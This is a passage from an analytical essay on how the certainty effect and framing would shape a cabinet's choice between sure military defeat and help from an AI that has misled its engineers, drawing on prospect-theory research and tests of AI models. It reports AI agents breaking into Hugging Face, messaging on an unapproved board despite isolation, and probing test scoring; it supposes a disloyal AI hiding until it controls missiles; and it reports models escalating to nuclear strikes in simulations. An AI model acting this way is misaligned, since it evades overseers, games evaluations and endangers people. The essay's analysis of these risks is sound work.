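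Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replies that the book argues for a claim about the world, not for a particular level of confidence in it. His own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and he thinks a non-expert who reads only this book shouldn't end up as pessimistic as its authors. This defends the book fairly well, but it also means a minister who has read the argument has no good reason to put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 100%.

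If catastrophe (C) is ten times as bad as defeat (D), any risk of catastrophe above 10% is too high, so an opponent of the AI's help doesn't need to claim that catastrophe is certain. Another participant in the exchange with MacAskill similarly argued that much weaker claims would support most of what MIRI wants governments to do. MacAskill worries that the stronger claim could backfire, because people who hear that only a decades-long global ban can save them may conclude they are doomed and give up.

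### Twenty operations at 5% each

If each operation carries an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 20 of them safely is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 64%. The table also gives the weights from the 1992 formula.

| Operations | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Weight, w(p) | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.111 | 2.2 |
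| 2 | 9.8% | 0.168 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.277 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.392 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.546 | 0.85 |

If winning the war takes all 20 operations, p is 64%. When C is twice D, the expected loss is then 1.28D from accepting and D from refusing. Prospect theory predicts a near tie, because people underweight a risk of that size. Under either theory, a cabinet that saw only the 5% risk per operation would accept.

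Approving the operations in batches also changes how the risk is judged. Once ten have gone well, the remaining ten carry a 40% risk, which is below the 50% threshold. A general who gets permission for the first ten "as a trial" will find the second ten easy to justify, although the whole campaign was a bad bet at the start.

An adviser who multiplies the risk up to 64% is assuming that each operation carries a separate 5% risk. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the system is disloyal, and that a disloyal system would strike at the first opportunity. Then the risk over all 20 operations is still 5%, and a single operation without an attack would show that the system is loyal. But a disloyal system might wait until it controls the missiles, in which case 19 operations without an attack would be very little evidence of loyalty.

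Harms gives an example of how this arithmetic can mislead. Someone who knows nothing in particular about the year 2093 might guess that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence that year. Making the same guess for each of a hundred years gives a 63% chance that everyone dies, even though the person knows nothing in particular about any of those years.

Splitting the danger into steps that must all occur makes it sound smaller. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, whom Harms is answering, estimates a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down in time and an 80% chance that it can then overpower humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.6%. Harms objects that people tend to pick middling numbers for each step and forget other routes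 to the same disaster. An adviser can therefore make the same AI sound more dangerous by adding up the risk year by year, or safer by splitting the disaster into steps, without learning anything new about the system.

### The pull of complete safety

Under the 1992 formula, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 35% to 30% lowers its weight from 0.360 to 0.328. Cutting the risk from 5% to zero lowers the weight from 0.111 to zero. Both cuts prevent the same expected loss, but the second removes 3.4 times as much weight.

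Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this in *Prospect Theory* with a game of Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three. They also asked 95 Stanford students about an insurance policy that cost half the normal premium but had only a 50% chance of covering any damage. If it didn't cover the damage, the company returned the premium. The students were told to imagine that they found ordinary insurance barely worth buying, and 80% turned down the cheaper policy.

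An assurance of complete safety would sway the ministers even more. If the catastrophe (C) is a hundred times as bad as defeat (D), prospect theory predicts that they will refuse the AI's help at a 1% risk. At zero risk they will accept it, however large C is. The engineers may only have reduced the risk from 1% to 0.5%, but telling the ministers "we have fixed it" would influence them far more than that reduction justifies.

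No amount of testing could show that the failure rate is zero. It takes about 300 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Even that calculation assumes the system will behave in war as it does in tests, and this system has already misled its engineers.

A partial fix can also sound complete. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an insurance policy covering fire but not flood can be seen either as full protection against fire or as a modest reduction in the total risk to a house. The statement "The AI can no longer copy itself to foreign computers" is ambiguous in the same way. If copying itself was one of several routes to catastrophe, the ministers need to know how much of the 5% risk remains.

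### "95% safe"

"95% safe" and "a 5% chance of catastrophe" give the same odds if "safe" means no catastrophe happens. Prospect theory doesn't clearly predict which description would make the cabinet more willing to take the risk. If talk of safety led the ministers to use catastrophe as their reference point, they would become more cautious, as the earlier threshold calculation showed. But they might simply find an option more attractive when it is described positively.

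Medical choices suggest that the way the AI danger is described would affect the faction's decision. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but 10% of patients died during or soon after it. Of the people who saw the figures as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw the same figures as death rates. Surgery, like the AI's help, carries a risk of immediate disaster, and more people accepted that risk when they read that 90% of patients lived than when they read that 10% died.

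If this carries over, describing the AI's help as "95% safe" would make the ministers more willing to accept it. The effect could be stronger if the briefing also described the alternative as "certain defeat", because it would then describe one option by its good outcome and the other by its bad one.

### Learning the risk from use

So far the ministers have read about the AI's danger. They might also learn about it by using the system, and people who learn odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight.

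Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them by sampling. One of their problems, which is close to the cabinet's choice, offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Among people who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss. Only 28% took it among those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons that drew sample outcomes.

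Small samples explain much of the difference. People typically drew about 15 times, or roughly seven times per option, and someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time. Similarly, if the true risk of catastrophe is 1% per operation, a cabinet has an 82% chance of completing 20 operations without one. The problem is worse with extinction, because nobody would survive to add that outcome to the sample.

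Ministers might therefore refuse the AI's help when a written estimate puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, then accept it a year later because its record is clean, even if the engineers' estimate hasn't changed. Their change of mind could be partly reasonable, because a clean record is evidence, but it would be a mistake to treat a short one as proof that the danger is tiny.

AI systems have already misbehaved seriously. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from each other during a test of their hacking skills, but METR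 reported that they exchanged messages on an unapproved board and that many of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

This is direct evidence that agents can act together without permission against a real target. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the attack didn't cause one. A minister could take the incident as proof that such failures are survivable, or find it so vivid that disaster seems close. It would be more useful to estimate p as the chance that the system takes some serious unauthorised action, multiplied by the chance that such an action becomes catastrophic. If those were 50% and 10%, p would be 5%. The Hugging Face attack should raise the first number, but it reveals little about the second, which depends on what the army has connected to the system.

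### What experiments on AI messages measured

Researchers have tested messages about AI on the public, but none of the messages offered a choice between sure defeat and a possible AI catastrophe. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports the experiment closest in subject, which concerned the US-China arms race. All the American respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some also read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. One urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

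Respondents then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and cooperating with China at some cost to American advantages. Only the Musk article clearly changed their answers, reducing agreement with the investment policy by 27%. The Hawking article also mentioned catastrophic war but had little effect, so the danger alone can't explain the result. Respondents also didn't treat the policies as alternatives, which the cabinet must do. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated.

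*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a different worry, that talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI does today. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which was greater throughout. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether such talk diverts funding or regulators' attention. For the cabinet, the findings show that even a headline can make people more worried about an AI catastrophe, but this does not necessarily mean they would accept defeat to avoid one.

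The most recent of these tests suggests that the worry may not lead to much action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction). In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest. Existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, but last or second to last in most other groups.

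This method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if every message had moved people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes people defensive because it reminds them of death, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The ministers' situation is also different, since they have to make a decision about the subject and don't need a reason to care about it.

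### How officials and executives describe the race

Some public statements about AI resemble the cabinet's briefing, which presents defeat as a fact and the AI danger as a probability. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. The White House declared at the start of its July 2025 AI Action Plan that the country is in a race for global dominance. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

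Wang's advertisement gave no probability for losing to China. But when he warned with Hendrycks and Schmidt that officials might gamble on AI, he described the danger as a double-digit *risk*.

The people quoted say that America must win, or describe a future with only two possible owners of AI, but none says outright that America will lose, or how likely defeat is. Ministers who hear a loss described without a probability may treat it as certain. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested, and a handful of quotations can't show how common the pattern is.

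Several commentators are clear exceptions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily", which makes defeat a possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the AI danger as the certain one. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that human-level AI is imminent a harmful distraction. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment said that artificial intelligence is winning the race between America and China.

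The evidence doesn't support treating defeat as certain. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading useful applications through the economy. The Chinese government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build such a system would need. Several Chinese companies want to build human-level AI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder works on reducing global catastrophic risks, so Transformer isn't a neutral party.

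Americans care about leading in AI but aren't sure who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
| Which country is more advanced? | China 36%, US 12%, about equal 18%, not sure 33% |

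Among Republicans, 54% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reported an earlier survey of 2,000 Americans, in which 37% rated its importance 10 out of 10 and 72% rated it at least 6. RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

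That conclusion goes further than the question, which covered only how much leadership matters. Neither survey measured what risk of an AI catastrophe people would accept to keep the lead. Someone can rate the importance of leadership 10 out of 10 and still refuse a 5% chance of extinction.

### Putting both dangers in the same terms

A fair briefing would give both dangers as probabilities, over the same period and in the same kind of words. If the adviser tells the ministers how many people would die in an AI catastrophe, he or she should also tell them how many would die in a defeat, and how many would survive each. Frequencies such as "20 in 100" may help, since in one experiment on the common-ratio effect, fewer people switched options when they saw the odds in that form.

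The forecast should cover the whole time the AI would stay connected to the army. A three-month forecast would include nearly all of the danger from the enemy but might leave out most of the danger from the AI. The briefing could look like this, with made-up numbers.

| Within five years | If the faction refuses the AI's help | If it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 3 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
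| Defeat without an AI catastrophe | 92 in 100 | 16 in 100 |
| Neither | 5 in 100 | 64 in 100 |

On these figures, accepting has the lower expected loss if the ministers think a catastrophe would be less than about 4.5 times as bad as defeat, and refusing does if they think it would be worse than that. With the table, they can make that judgement themselves, whereas describing the choice as "certain defeat or a 95% safe AI" pushes them towards an answer before they have compared how bad the two outcomes would be.

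If the advisers sincerely believe defeat is certain, they should write "100 in 100" in the first column and explain what rules out a truce, a new ally or a mistake by the enemy.

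## How leaders and AI models choose when defeat looks certain

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and members of the public, who were not facing defeat in a war. Political scientists have looked for the same behaviour in the decisions of real leaders, and other researchers have tested AI models of the kind that might advise them. In the studies below, no leader or model had the option of accepting help from an AI they distrusted, so applying the findings to the cabinet still requires inference.

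### Leaders who see themselves losing

Scholars who apply prospect theory to foreign policy usually claim that leaders take bigger risks when they are losing. McDermott (1998), in *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, asks why American presidents sometimes take "crazy risks", such as the failed attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. She expects presidents to be cautious when things are going well and bold when they aren't, whatever their personalities. Her cases include Jimmy Carter's decisions about admitting the deposed Shah of Iran to the United States, because Carter answered the same question differently at different times. A fixed taste for risk can't explain that change, though new information or political pressure might.

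Levy (2003), in *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science*, describes the same pattern, the reflection effect, in a survey covering American politics, international relations and law. The reflection effect can appear even when no loss is certain, so it isn't enough to establish the certainty effect. To find the certainty effect in a president's decisions, a historian would need two similar crises, one in which defeat was certain without a gamble and one in which it was only likely, and such pairs are rare.

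McDermott also separates judging how likely the outcomes are from deciding which risk to take. Prospect theory covers only the decision, and leaders may already have misjudged the probabilities by then. They may judge a crisis by its resemblance to an earlier one, such as Munich or Vietnam. They may think an event is common because examples come easily to mind, or stay too close to the first number they hear. A minister might therefore call defeat certain because the war reminds him of a famous collapse, and he would be wrong about q, the probability of defeat, before the certainty effect influenced him.

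The danger from the AI is even harder to judge. McDermott points out that estimates for events without precedent, such as nuclear war and global warming, are highly subjective. The engineers' estimate of p is subjective for the same reason.

### Japan in 1941 and the choice of reference point

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 looks like a gamble to avoid a sure loss. That summer the United States cut off Japan's main supply of oil, and it wanted Japanese troops out of China. Japan's leaders chose to fight a country with a far larger economy rather than give way or wait while their oil ran down.

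If Japan's leaders measured losses from the empire they held in 1941, giving way was a sure loss and war offered a chance of avoiding it, so the attack on Pearl Harbor fits prospect theory. But if they had measured from Japan's position before it seized Manchuria in 1931, leaving China would have been no loss, and the theory would predict more caution. A historian who already knows about the attack can pick the reference point that makes it fit. Levy ends his survey with the "conceptual and methodological problems" of applying the theory to politics, and this is a serious one. A fair test would use documents from before the decision to establish what the leaders regarded as a loss.

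We also can't tell from the attack alone how Japan's leaders weighed the odds. If they thought giving way was nearly as bad as losing a war, D was close to C, and fighting would have had the higher expected utility even when defeat was very likely. The certainty effect would matter only if they accepted odds they would have rejected if their decline had been likely instead of certain.

For the cabinet, the lesson is to ask ministers what they count as a loss before they choose.

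### Leaders who will lose power either way

Leaders may also gamble without making any mistake about probabilities. If a leader will lose power after any defeat, a worse defeat leaves him little worse off, while an unlikely victory might keep him in power. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, build a model of such a leader. The outcome of the war, x, runs from 0, the worst for his country, to 1, the best. He needs the support of a group of n people. Each backs him with probability x in the simplest version, and he stays in power if at least half of them do. He cares only about staying. His chance of doing so is roughly

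Φ(√n × (x − 1/2))

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a chosen point. Goemans and Fey illustrate the model with a group of 200. The table uses that number to compare a sure outcome with a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower x by 0.2.

| Expected outcome of the war, x | Chance of keeping power with that outcome for certain | Chance of keeping power with the gamble |
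|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (losing) | 8% | 46% |
| 0.6 (winning) | 92% | 54% |

The gamble doesn't change the average outcome for the country in either row. It helps the losing leader because an outcome of 0.2 would remove him, but an outcome of 0.4 almost certainly would too, so he has little to lose. The winning leader has a safe job and would be foolish to risk it. So a leader who follows expected utility theory can gamble when he is losing and play safe when he is winning, just as prospect theory predicts.

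The same reasoning can lead a leader to accept the AI's help despite a very high risk of catastrophe. Suppose a prime minister has an 8% chance of keeping power after defeat, is sure to keep it after victory, and considers losing power as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe, as he might if the enemy plans to execute him. If the AI's help brings catastrophe with probability p and victory otherwise, it gives him a 1 − p chance of keeping power, so he accepts whenever p is below 92%. If the catastrophe is twice as bad for the country as defeat, the country's losses justify accepting only when p is below 50%.

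For a leader who fears for his job, the certainty of defeat has no extra effect. If the chance of defeat falls from 100% to 95%, his threshold falls in proportion, from 92% to about 87%. Prospect theory predicts a larger drop when defeat stops being certain. In principle, the size of the drop could therefore distinguish him from a leader who overweights certainty.

Promising the leader safe exile would be a more practical test. If exile is half as good to him as power, refusing is worth 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.54, and his threshold falls to 46%. The promise does nothing for the country, so if it changed his mind, his own fate must have influenced the decision. An enemy could also easily use such a promise to make the AI less attractive to him.

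Goemans and Fey contrast their model with that of Downs and Rocke (1994), which they call the best-known formal work on leaders' incentives to take risks. In the earlier model, the leader knows more than the voters about the likely result of a conflict and about his own taste for adventure, and how voters try to deal with this gives some leaders a reason to gamble. Goemans and Fey show that leaders may gamble even when everyone has the same information. Greater openness with the public might therefore not stop a cabinet from taking the risk.

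### Germany's gamble with submarines

Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's decision, at the turn of 1917, to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. This meant sinking merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. In their account, Germany's leaders were desperate for a peace that would satisfy the people whose support they needed. They launched the campaign knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States declared war in April 1917, and Germany lost the following year.

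This resembles the cabinet's choice. The leaders expected a bad outcome, had a new way of fighting that might prevent it, and knew that using it could lead to something worse. They accepted a danger they thought more likely than not.

But American entry threatened Germany with a heavier defeat, not extinction. For leaders who expected to lose power anyway, C may have been barely larger than D. Expected utility theory and prospect theory both predict a gamble in that case, so we can't tell from the decision which one describes the leaders better. Nor can we tell whether they would have run the same risk with a weapon that might have killed everyone, including themselves and their families.

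In the model, the enemy can prevent a losing leader from gambling by offering a settlement the leader prefers. According to Goemans and Fey, Britain understood the danger from German submarines in late 1916 but wouldn't offer terms that might have ended the war and removed Germany's reason to gamble.

The cabinet's enemy would have a stronger reason to make an offer, because an AI catastrophe could destroy both sides. But it might doubt that a catastrophe was likely, or suspect the cabinet of exaggerating the danger to get better terms. An offer would give the cabinet an alternative to both certain defeat and the risk of catastrophe.

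### The certainty effect in AI models

A cabinet might ask an AI model for advice on this choice, possibly a different model from the one it distrusts. Because models learn from human writing, they could pick up people's habits in making choices.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested the certainty effect directly in *Instructed to Bias*. They gave language models many dollar versions of Kahneman and Tversky's choice between winning 3,000 and a chance of winning 4,000. They measured how much more often each model chose the smaller prize when it was certain than when both probabilities were a quarter as large.

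| Model family | Increase before training to follow instructions | Increase after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 points | 67 points |
| Mistral | 3 points | 29 points |
| T5 | 9 points | 17 points |

The effect was larger after training in all three families. GPT-3 showed an increase of 24 points after instruction training alone, and 67 points when it had also learned from people's ratings of its answers. The training that makes a model useful as an adviser may therefore also strengthen the certainty effect. However, the untrained GPT-3 didn't necessarily reason better, since it could have scored zero by paying little attention to the odds.

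These results are weak evidence about how a current model would weigh a sure defeat, because all the models tested are now obsolete and the prizes were gains rather than losses. The original problem is also famous, so it and the usual human answers may have been in the models' training data.

### Newer tests of wording

Framing experiments come closer to the cabinet's choice because they include sure losses. Chandramouli and Gernand's 2026 study, in which students could open cards of extra detail, also tested six AI models. The models made 11,519 choices in scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario was worded once as gains and once as losses. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the sure option when the wording emphasised losses.

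| Model | Gap with no extra detail | Gap with four cards of detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |

Without the cards, all six models showed the usual human pattern. The cards reduced the gap for five of them, but the details they gave about the gamble were mostly unfavourable and may simply have made the models more cautious.

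One scenario still affected GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after they had read the cards. When the sure option was that "400 people will die for certain", GPT-4.1 chose it 73% of the time and GPT-4o 66%, compared with at least 97% in every other scenario. This scenario is the most like certain defeat because it combines a sure loss with deaths. It also most resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, so the models may have been repeating a familiar answer. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test which explanation was right.

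Small changes in wording also mattered. With no cards, one model's gap varied by as much as 50 points between paraphrases that kept the same numbers and gain or loss framing. An adviser who tested a model with a single prompt could easily misjudge how it would respond to the cabinet's briefing.

These six models answered without working through the problem, but newer systems often reason first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. That is encouraging, but choosing between two options isn't the same as giving advice. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who asked seven models for advice on high-stakes questions and stated the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Most changes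 were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were outright reversals.

The cabinet could test whether wording affects a model's advice by asking the same question in several new conversations, measuring the outcomes against victory in some and against defeat in others. If the recommendation changes with the wording, the ministers shouldn't rely on it. A consistent recommendation could still be wrong for other reasons, including a bad estimate of p.

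### Gambling over a border and a championship

Payne (2025) included war among the scenarios in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, which Chandramouli and Gernand had not done. He found that a scenario's subject could affect the models' choices as much as whether it involved gains or losses. He collected 2,550 decisions from five models: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4. In each scenario, the models chose between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, all of which had the same expected value.

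| Story | Took the sure option: loss version | Took the sure option: gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% |
| Naval crisis | 24% | 55% |
| Trade route | 88% | 82% |
| Business merger | 66% | 62% |
| Career change | 87% | 42% |
| Championship game | 8% | 89% |

In the border dispute, the models chose the middle option, matching the enemy's forces, 74.8% of the time in the loss version and 32.5% of the time in the gain version. The effect was small for the trade route and the merger, and it reversed for the career change, where the models were more cautious when they faced losses. A model's behaviour with money or jobs is therefore a poor guide to what it would recommend in a war.

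The military stories are a limited guide to the cabinet's choice because their certain option, negotiation, recovered half of the disputed territory, whereas the cabinet's certain option is total defeat. The models also chose the most aggressive option, to escalate, in only one of more than 700 valid decisions in the three international stories told in English. When Payne translated the border dispute into French, they chose it in 6.4% of decisions in the loss version and 3.3% in the gain version.

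The championship game is the closest match to the cabinet's choice. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, and according to the prompt, "defeat is inevitable" without an effective response. The models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time, compared with 1% in the gain version.

But the two versions differ in more than wording, because the game is tied in the gain version. A good coach would also play safe when a small lead could win and take risks when nothing else could. This is the same reasoning as in Goemans and Fey's model, and it needs no certainty effect. The payoffs in the prompt also leave no way to win, since even the riskiest play could prevent only two more points. GPT-4o's explanation still described this play as the only realistic chance of a comeback, so its answer followed the story more than the stated payoffs.

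An AI adviser could make the same mistake when it reads the cabinet's briefing. If ministers describe the enemy's advance at length but give the AI's chance of stopping it in a single line, the adviser might recommend using the AI because a bold move seems to fit the story. A useful check would be whether the recommendation changes when the AI in the briefing can't win the war either.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices as pure mathematics problems. The effect of gains and losses disappeared, and the models almost always said that the three options were equally good, which was correct because the prompts told them to value every point equally. When Payne made them pick one option, they picked the sure one in all 399 valid answers. This isn't evidence that they would accept a sure defeat, because they were breaking a tie and the sure result was always an improvement.

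The story in a prompt could sway a model even when it calculated the expected values. In one answer about losing territory, o3 worked out that all the options had the same expected value, then chose to match the enemy's forces because it thought negotiating would reward the enemy and invite more attacks. That is a reasonable concern, but the numbers in the prompt didn't include it. An adviser may therefore calculate correctly and still base its recommendation mostly on something else. Payne also found no consistent difference between the models that reasoned at length and the others, which seems to conflict with the result from Ge and colleagues. His gain and loss versions often described different situations, which might explain the disagreement.

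### Nuclear crises with a deadline

A single question can't show what a model does as defeat approaches. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival powers in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see. These included 175 for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy major cities and 1,000 for full nuclear war.

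Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side that controlled more territory won. A model that was behind near the deadline therefore faced almost certain defeat unless it did something drastic.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. The median of its highest choices rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne reports that it escalated after reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude's median was about 850 in both kinds of game, so deadlines don't affect every model in this way.

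The deadlines came with particular stories, however, and some of those stories encouraged the use of nuclear weapons.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt says will follow failure | GPT-5.2's highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Loss of credibility with allies | 125–250 |
| Shift of power | None | Decline or continued subordination | 175–450 |
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | Total loss of the mining concession | 450–725 |
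| Military standoff | 12 turns | A major strategic defeat | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | End of the government and of independence | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | Certain destruction | 950–1,000 |

In the last scenario, each side's prompt states that hesitation means annihilation and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". A model acting on this premise has nothing to lose by attacking, since D is as large as C. Expected utility theory would predict its attack, so the attack would not be evidence of the certainty effect. The regime survival prompt also encourages an attack, by stating that the leader must consider all options when the alternative is national annihilation.

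The race for minerals is a better test of the deadline's effect. The loser gives up a mining concession, which is much less serious than a nuclear war, and the prompt doesn't urge anyone to use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached at least a limited nuclear strike in both of its games in this scenario. Either the approach of a final defeat affected it strongly, or it was playing to win a game in which nobody really dies. There were only two such games, and none of the 21 games overall tested whether a 90% chance of defeat would have less effect than certain defeat.

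Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars were accidents. Under the rules, each choice at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 chose 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000, which is full nuclear war. Gemini was the only model that chose full nuclear war deliberately, which it did by the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

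The accidents make the simulation a little more like the cabinet's choice. By choosing a large nuclear campaign to escape defeat, GPT-5.2 also risked an unintended catastrophe. But it may not have weighed that risk. The explanation Payne quotes for its choice of 725 describes the strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited" and doesn't mention an accident. The ministers would at least have the engineers' estimate of p.

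No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. An AI adviser with the same habit might never recommend surrender to the cabinet, whatever the value of p. Yet in the 2025 experiment, other models often chose to negotiate. The difference may come from the models, from playing against an opponent or from having to win, and 21 games can't separate these explanations.

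The simulations are also relevant to p. GPT-5.2 looked restrained when it had plenty of time, and its opponents relied on that. On the last turn of the regime survival game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at conventional war because it had so often threatened more than it did. GPT-5.2 chose the large nuclear campaign, even though it had noted six turns earlier that time pressure and talk of survival could bias its assessments. Engineers who estimate p from peacetime tests could make Gemini's mistake, so they should also test the system in simulated wars that it is about to lose.

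Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint may come from training on human ratings, which would make it reluctant to escalate but still able to. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The three models already have successors, which may behave differently.

Researchers could fairly easily give AI models the cabinet's actual choice. They could describe a war that the faction will certainly lose, offer help from a system that has misled its engineers, and raise p until the model refuses. They could repeat the test with a 95% chance of defeat, and again with both original probabilities cut to a quarter. A model that followed expected utility theory would lower its threshold by a twentieth in the second test and leave it unchanged in the third. A larger fall in either test would be evidence of the certainty effect in that model, but not in the ministers it advised.

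## Whether extra weight on certainty is a mistake

A minister who thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as defeat, yet accepts a 60% risk of it to escape sure defeat, violates expected utility theory. This is a mistake only if the theory is right about how people should choose. The American statistician Leonard Savage thought the theory was right, and he changed one of his own answers to Allais's problem to comply with it.

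### Savage changes an answer

Savage based his case on what he called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. By the same reasoning, if two options have the same outcome whenever some event happens, that event gives no reason to prefer one option over the other.

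Over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais showed Savage his two choices, and Savage gave the pair of answers that conflicts with this principle. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, trace how he changed his mind. Savage rewrote the problem as the 100-ticket lottery described earlier, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, and ignored tickets 12 to 100. With the 11 tickets that remained, both choices came down to whether he would trade a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2.5 million. He decided he would keep the gift, so he stood by his preference for the sure prize and reversed his other answer. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though his original answer still appealed to him.

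Savage compared this to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who adds a radio for $93.85 because the total hardly changes. If he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. Savage thought the man was wrong to want the radio, but Dietrich and colleagues object that Savage never explained why. To be consistent, the man must change one of his two preferences, but consistency doesn't determine which one.

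The cabinet has the same problem if it promises in peacetime to refuse the AI's help and then accepts it when war comes. Refusing and accepting have the same result if peace lasts, so Savage would tell the ministers to ignore that possibility and imagine that war has begun. But refusing would then mean certain defeat, and the ministers give extra weight to certainty. A minister could do as Savage advises, find that he would rather gamble than lose for certain, and drop the peacetime promise. He would then be consistent, but he would be accepting an expected loss of 1.2 to avoid a sure loss of 1.

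Expected utility theory permits this only if he also changes his mind about the outcomes. Someone who is always willing to accept a 60% risk of catastrophe to avoid certain defeat must think catastrophe is less than 1.67 times as bad as defeat. If the minister would still rather face a 50% chance of defeat than a 30% chance of catastrophe, the certainty of defeat has probably distorted his wartime choice.

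### Allais's defence

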